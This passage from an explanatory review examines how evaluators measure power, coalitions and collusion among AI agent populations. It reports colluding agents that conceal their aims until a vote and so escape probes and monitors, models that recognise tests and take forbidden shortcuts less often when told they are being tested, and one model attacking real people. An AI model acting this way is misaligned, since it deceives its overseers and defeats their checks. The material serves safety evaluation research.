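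The main result was null. On a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved opinions 0.057 points further than one account in the four main models (95% interval −0.009 to 0.125). In three larger models, the difference was −0.040 (−0.113 to 0.035). The preregistered criterion also required a positive effect in at least two thirds of the topics, but the main models showed one in only two of the four topics. The intervals are narrow enough to make a large advantage unlikely under these conditions. Real campaigns may still benefit from several accounts because more accounts can reach more people, an advantage the experiment deliberately removed.

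In a clearer secondary result, agents that saw the ranked posts ended up with slightly more similar wording than the control group, by 0.008 in the main models and 0.011 in the larger ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment can't show whether the ranking or just seeing other agents' posts caused this. The 112 blocks also reuse the same four seeds and four topics, so they are not fully independent replications.

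### When the model is gone

Providers can update or retire hosted models, which may make an exact rerun impossible. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues set out to extend Emergence World, the Grok model from the original experiment was no longer available, and Emergence World's developers had not published the simulation engine. The researchers wrote their own version and adjusted it until the results resembled the violent original, so the resemblance doesn't independently confirm the original finding. Reusing a seed didn't reproduce a run either, because the seed fixed the simulated town's random choices but not the model's replies.

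Model updates can also distort a comparison within a study. Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek under one model name for agents that talked and under another for agents that didn't, and they didn't record the exact versions. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the models rather than from talking. Alternating the conditions over time would spread the effect of an unannounced update across both.

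Dochkina identifies the versions of hosted models only by the times of the runs. Such gaps are common. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations, and none reported the system fingerprint, a code that helps identify the exact build behind a hosted model. In 77% of cases, the papers and their linked materials did not fully specify how the software assembled prompts and interpreted replies. A single person coded the papers, so the percentage is approximate.

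For a rerun, researchers need to archive:

- the model's weights or, for a hosted model, its exact version, fingerprint and dates of use
- every prompt as the model received it, including memories, and the sampling settings
- the code that schedules agents, decides what each one sees, interprets replies and handles errors
- the seeds and starting states
- the complete log in order, with the analysis code and the judge's prompts

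*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format that describes the environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation measures separately, so that another team can change one and keep the rest.

If a hosted model disappears, others can still check the scores from a complete log, but nobody can run the population with a new seed. Proprietary software can also prevent new runs. Alisch and colleagues offer their analysis code on request but have not released the platform that runs their worlds. Usman and Williamson used only models with downloadable weights and published their code and logs, so outsiders can rescore the runs, add seeds or substitute other models.

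## Do these scores measure power well enough for a safety evaluation?

A score can rank the same agent first in every run without measuring power. Suppose an evaluator ranks agents by betweenness (how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between other agents), and the same agent comes first in all ten runs. The ranking is reliable, but that agent may just write to more colleagues than the others do. Before treating betweenness as a measure of power, the evaluator needs a validity argument, which is evidence that a score measures what it is meant to measure.

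### What a validity argument needs

The score should agree with measures of power that work differently. For example, the evaluator could switch off one agent at a time and record how often the group's decision changes. The decision should change most often when the missing agent has high betweenness.

The score should also add something to a simple count of activity. On Moltbook, betweenness had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of agents an agent addressed. Suppose each of the two also had a correlation of 0.6 with control over decisions. The partial correlation, which is what remains between betweenness and control when activity is held constant, would be

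(0.6 − 0.88 × 0.6)/√((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.19

so betweenness would tell the evaluator little that the number of contacts didn't.

Capability needs a separate check, because a capable agent may get its way by being right. One option is to use copies of the same model for all the agents and give one copy the central position. If the copies swap positions and control over decisions stays with the central position, that control comes from the position and not from capability.

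For safety, the most important evidence is whether a score predicts later outcomes. To test this, the evaluator computes the score early in a run, gives the agents conflicting goals, and checks whether the high-scoring agents get their way. No published study appears to have done all of this with a population of AI agents, though several have done parts of it.

Measures of power concentration have the weakest support. Which agents count as central often depends on the centrality measure, and analyses of Moltbook disagreed about whether it had lasting leaders. Ji and colleagues' authority score is hard to separate from activity. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that false claims spread further from central agents, which is some evidence that centrality has predictive value. *Colosseum* (2026) planted colluding groups in cooperative teams. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources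 reliably reached their goals, while groups of ordinary departments sometimes failed because they had fewer actions available. Control of a resource is therefore a better-supported sign of power than network position, and an evaluator can often identify it from the system's permissions.

Researchers have tested coalition measures mainly on coalitions they created themselves. *Colosseum* uses a judge model to rate the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and also measures what the agents did. Comparing the two is useful because agents can discuss collusion without carrying it out, or collude without discussing it. It is harder to distinguish a coalition from agents that merely behave alike. METR's data on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, had no comparison group of agents that never found the message board.

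Influence scores have the best support, provided the researcher intervenes. Vaid's experiments changed only what agents saw, so differences in activity or capability can't explain the results. Yang's measure of how strongly a model responds to a group discussion also predicted how far groups of agents running that model would converge. Scores based only on observation are much less trustworthy, since transfer entropy linked almost every pair of learners that had never met. Even a valid influence score doesn't measure control, because an agent can persuade four colleagues and still be outvoted by six others.

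### Planting a structure and looking for it

Ethologists test ranking methods on simulated animals whose fighting strength they know. An evaluator can test a power score the same way, by building populations of agents with a known structure and checking whether the score detects it.

1. Build many populations that differ only in the structure planted in them: a power-holder, a coalition, or neither.
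2. Confirm that the planted structure works. The power-holder must be able to change outcomes, and the coalition's members must act on their shared goal.
3. Compute the score without knowing which population is which.
4. Use some of the populations without a planted structure to set an alarm threshold that only 1% of them exceed.
5. On the remaining populations, record how often the score detects the structure, how often it points to the right agents, and how often it raises an alarm when there is nothing to find.
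6. Repeat with new prompts and models, and leave the threshold unchanged.

The populations without a power-holder or coalition should include some that look as if they had one.

| Population | Correct result | What a wrong result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One quiet agent can block any decision | Power-holder | The score depends on activity |
| One agent talks a lot but has no special rights | Nothing | The score mistakes activity for power |
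| Three agents pursue a hidden shared goal | Coalition of three | The score misses concealed cooperation |
| Three agents receive that goal and refuse it | Nothing | The score detects the instruction, not the cooperation |
| Copies of one model have no contact | Nothing | The score mistakes similarity for cooperation |

The idea of including agents that refuse to collude comes from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026). The paper tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its messages, on simulated committees of three to eight agents. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, a hidden group had private instructions to push through the worse option. Earlier work had reported near-perfect detection, but every colluder in it had been told to collude and no honest agent had. When the paper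 added agents that received the instruction and declined, one published probe could no longer distinguish them from colluders. A second detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders.

The timing of the score also matters. A rule that only checked who had voted for the colluders' option separated colluding from honest committees almost perfectly after the vote, but it detected nothing beforehand, when there was still time to act. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote. Even a reader given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. A network score computed from the same public record may be similarly limited.

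Computing the score blind, as in step 3, prevents an error that is easy to miss. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyses an incident in which agents used a wiki as an improvised message channel and posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names. The first version of its null model included only pairs of names that the researchers had already selected using the true identities the model was supposed to test. As a result, the real data were certain to reach the highest score the null model could produce.

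The test needs many populations. If 300 populations without any structure produce no false alarms, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 1%. If the score detects 18 of 20 planted coalitions, the true detection rate could be from 68% to 99%.

A planted coalition may also differ from one that forms by itself. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) took probes trained on agents told to collude and applied them to agents that had started favouring one another when judging each other's work. Three of the probes did no better than chance, and one gave a weak signal. It was unclear whether those agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly, so there may have been no deliberate collusion for the probes to detect. Detecting planted coalitions is therefore a minimum requirement for a score, and it doesn't guarantee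 that the score will detect coalitions nobody designed.

### Power that the messages don't show

An agent that controls what others read may hardly appear in the conversation. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) ran 365 groups of five agents, all on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some groups, a visible leader summarised the discussion under its own name at fixed turns. In others, a hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages at fixed turns, and the workers saw the result as an automatic policy update. The rest had no leader. Half of the conditions added long ethical instructions to every agent's prompt.

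In group discussions with those instructions, visible leaders spoke more than their workers (1,433 words on average against 1,238), while hidden orchestrators spoke less than theirs (981 against 1,143). Hidden orchestrators put 44% of their actions into a private monologue, compared with 11% for their workers. Ranking agents by how much they say would therefore tend to place a visible leader at the top and a hidden one at the bottom.

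The orchestrator's prompt said that the other members could not directly see its statements, which alone may have led it to say less. Word counts are still an unreliable measure of power, because a hidden coordinator in a real product may get a similar instruction. But Fukui assigned the power without measuring it, so the comparison doesn't show how much the edits changed what the groups decided.

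Fukui also had groups review a software specification with three planted errors. By keyword scoring, all 125 groups found at least one, regardless of who was in charge. But the same scoring produced hits in all 60 groups that reviewed a specification without planted errors, so the result is weak evidence that hidden control had no effect on the work.

An evaluator could look for this kind of power by comparing each original message with the version other agents received. They could then rerun the group with the edits switched off to see how many decisions depended on those edits.

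### Are the agents acting out a script?

Some researchers doubt that group behaviour in such simulations emerges from the agents. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements: varied agents, real interaction, memory, minimal steering by the prompt, agents that can't guess the hypothesis, and comparison with real human data. At least 91.1% failed one or more of them. Six recent models that were shown the simulations' instructions correctly inferred the purpose in 65.2% of cases.

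The six models also judged that about half of the prompts steered the agents too much. That figure is rough, because GPT-5.6 approved 28% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 approved 73%.

The audit's reproductions are more convincing. In one simulation of fake news, the prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Another simulation had tested whether trios of agents settle into "balanced" relationships, for example by treating an enemy's enemy as a friend. Agents that could see a list of everyone's relationships ended up balanced 60.7% of the time, and some cited balance theory in their reasoning. When they had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. Even the higher figure may not indicate a preference for balance. If a coin toss decided each pair's shared relationship,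 62.5% of trios would be balanced, because five of the eight possible patterns count as balanced.

One result held up when agents had to get to know each other through conversation instead of seeing how many friends each had. A few agents still collected far more links than the rest.

The data-leakage objection applies even with a neutral prompt, because models could still repeat results from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg, who raised it, suggest testing agents on a newly invented game, but acknowledge that researchers would need to know how people behave in it. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that their populations also developed collective biases and tipping points. Those tipping points varied widely between models, which is hard to explain if every model was just repeating the same literature.

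In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can predict a result also reproduce it. They built simulations of 30 classic experiments on people, each with one adjustable social factor. Eight models first predicted the direction of the effect and then acted as the participants. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so guessing gives about 0 and a perfect record gives 1.

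All eight models did worse at simulation than at prediction. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for prediction but only 0.453 for simulation. On the seven tasks about networks and communication, the closest to the subject of this research, the average simulation score was 0.011. Paraphrasing the general role instruction moved GLM-5.3's score between 0.220 and 0.593.

These findings count against using agents as stand-ins for people, but they also weaken the leakage objection. If agents just acted out what they had read, their simulations should have matched their predictions. Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised its score by 0.067, which was not statistically significant. Knowing how an experiment usually ends is not enough for a model to reproduce it, though models may still copy familiar patterns in some settings.

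A safety evaluation studies the agents themselves, not as substitutes for people. *The PIMMUR Principles* limits its criticism to claims about human society and leaves aside studies that describe AI societies for their own sake. If a "junior" agent lets a "senior" one delete a database because it learned from human texts to respect seniority, the deletion does the same damage even though the hierarchy is copied. Steering agents with a prompt that tells them to obey the team leader would spoil a study of how leadership emerges, but if the product's prompt includes that line, the evaluator has to measure its effects too.

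This reply means that a simulation no longer needs to match human groups, but it does need the prompts, tools, permissions and models of the system that people will use. A dominance hierarchy that appears only in a stylised game is poor evidence about a team of coding agents, whether or not the agents copied it.

### When the test environment creates the effect

A test result can also have nothing to do with the agents. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) re-examined their own simulation of agents that buy and sell hotel rooms. They had tested two safeguards together. One stopped the seller from asking about the buyer's budget, and the other stopped it from forcing extras such as breakfast into the basic price. The safeguards seemed to raise welfare (the combined gain of buyer and seller) for all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested.

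However, the two versions of the market also used different forms. Sellers under the safeguards listed a basic room with optional extras, and the buyer's software picked the best combination. Sellers without the safeguards had to offer a single package that the buyer could only accept or reject. Zhu and Chang then gave both versions the same form and buying procedure.

| Model size | Welfare gain, different forms | Welfare gain, same form | 95% interval, same form |
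|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

Most of the benefit for the smallest model had come from the form. A study of hierarchy could go wrong in the same way. If teams with a leader must fill in a field for the final decision and leaderless teams write free text, a script will find clear decisions more often in the teams with a leader, which may make them look more centralised.

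The prompts also may not have produced the behaviour they described. Sellers under pressure to make a profit earned less than sellers with the standard self-interested prompt (33.8 against 57.5). Three buyer profiles with two runs each provide too little data to show that the pressure backfired, but the result does not support the assumption that the prompt produced a profit-maximising seller. Likewise, calling an agent the leader does not establish that it leads, so a planted-structure test has to confirm that the agent assigned power actually has it.

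Zhu and Chang then replaced the sellers with simple programs whose behaviour they knew. The safeguards lowered welfare by 24.5 when the program maximised profit, and raised it by 18.7 when the program forced wasteful extras on buyers. The buyers gained 44.0 in both cases, so reporting only their side would have hidden the difference. Zhu and Chang now classify their original result as invalid and the corrected one as inconclusive about whether the safeguards work.

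### Agents that suspect a test

Even a realistic test may not show how agents behave in use if they recognise it as a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

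A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. Unexpectedly, the models behaved less safely in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

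*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in one environment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Developers may not publish enough for outsiders to correct for such effects. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

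In a population, such effects could distort measures of structure. Agents that think they are in a test of power-seeking might yield to one another more than usual, which would make a hierarchy look flatter. Copies of one model would probably react alike, and their sudden agreement could look like a coalition. An evaluator can estimate the distortion by running the same population with different descriptions of the test's purpose and comparing the scores.

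Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the agents believe the test is a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an evaluation in which the model tried to attack real people outside the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, a group of agents taking control of a test system is a warning whatever the agents believed, but good behaviour may only mean that they recognised the test.

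### What a score may support

How much evidence a score needs depends on what the evaluator wants to do with it.

Comparing designs is the least demanding use of these scores, because only the difference between two scores matters. If a developer is choosing between two ways of connecting twenty agents, the populations should match in size, schedule and stage of the run, and each design needs enough runs with different random seeds to separate a real difference from chance. The evaluator also needs evidence that higher scores go with more control over outcomes in designs of this kind. To test this, the evaluator could put a hostile agent in the most central position of several designs and count how many group decisions it changes. If it changes fewer decisions in the less centralised designs, centralisation scores can help developers choose between similar designs later.

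A score used as an alarm also needs known detection and false-alarm rates under the conditions of actual use. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate lost that guarantee when the wording of the prompts changed. Even when the rates are known, most alarms can be false if the problem is rare. Mohsin and Rahman's probe for agents' decisions caught 45% of attempts at collusion with a 1% false-alarm rate. If one population in a thousand contained a coalition, an alarm with these rates would detect 45 of the 100 coalitions among 100,000 populations and raise 999 false alarms, so about 4% of the alarms would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads someone to read the transcripts, but not if it shuts the system down.

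A pass mark needs the most evidence because a single score has to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. The evaluator would have to know how much harm to expect at each score and show that this relationship holds across models, tasks and group sizes. An unadjusted linearity score can't meet this requirement because the score expected by chance changes with the number of agents.

If these scores had a pass mark, developers would also design their systems to meet it. A star of six agents in which the hub holds the only password to the backups has a centralisation of 1. If the developer connects all the other agents to one another, centralisation falls to 0, but the hub still holds the only password. A better requirement would be that no agent may delete the backups without a second agent's approval, because an evaluator can check the permissions and then have each agent try to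 delete the backups alone.
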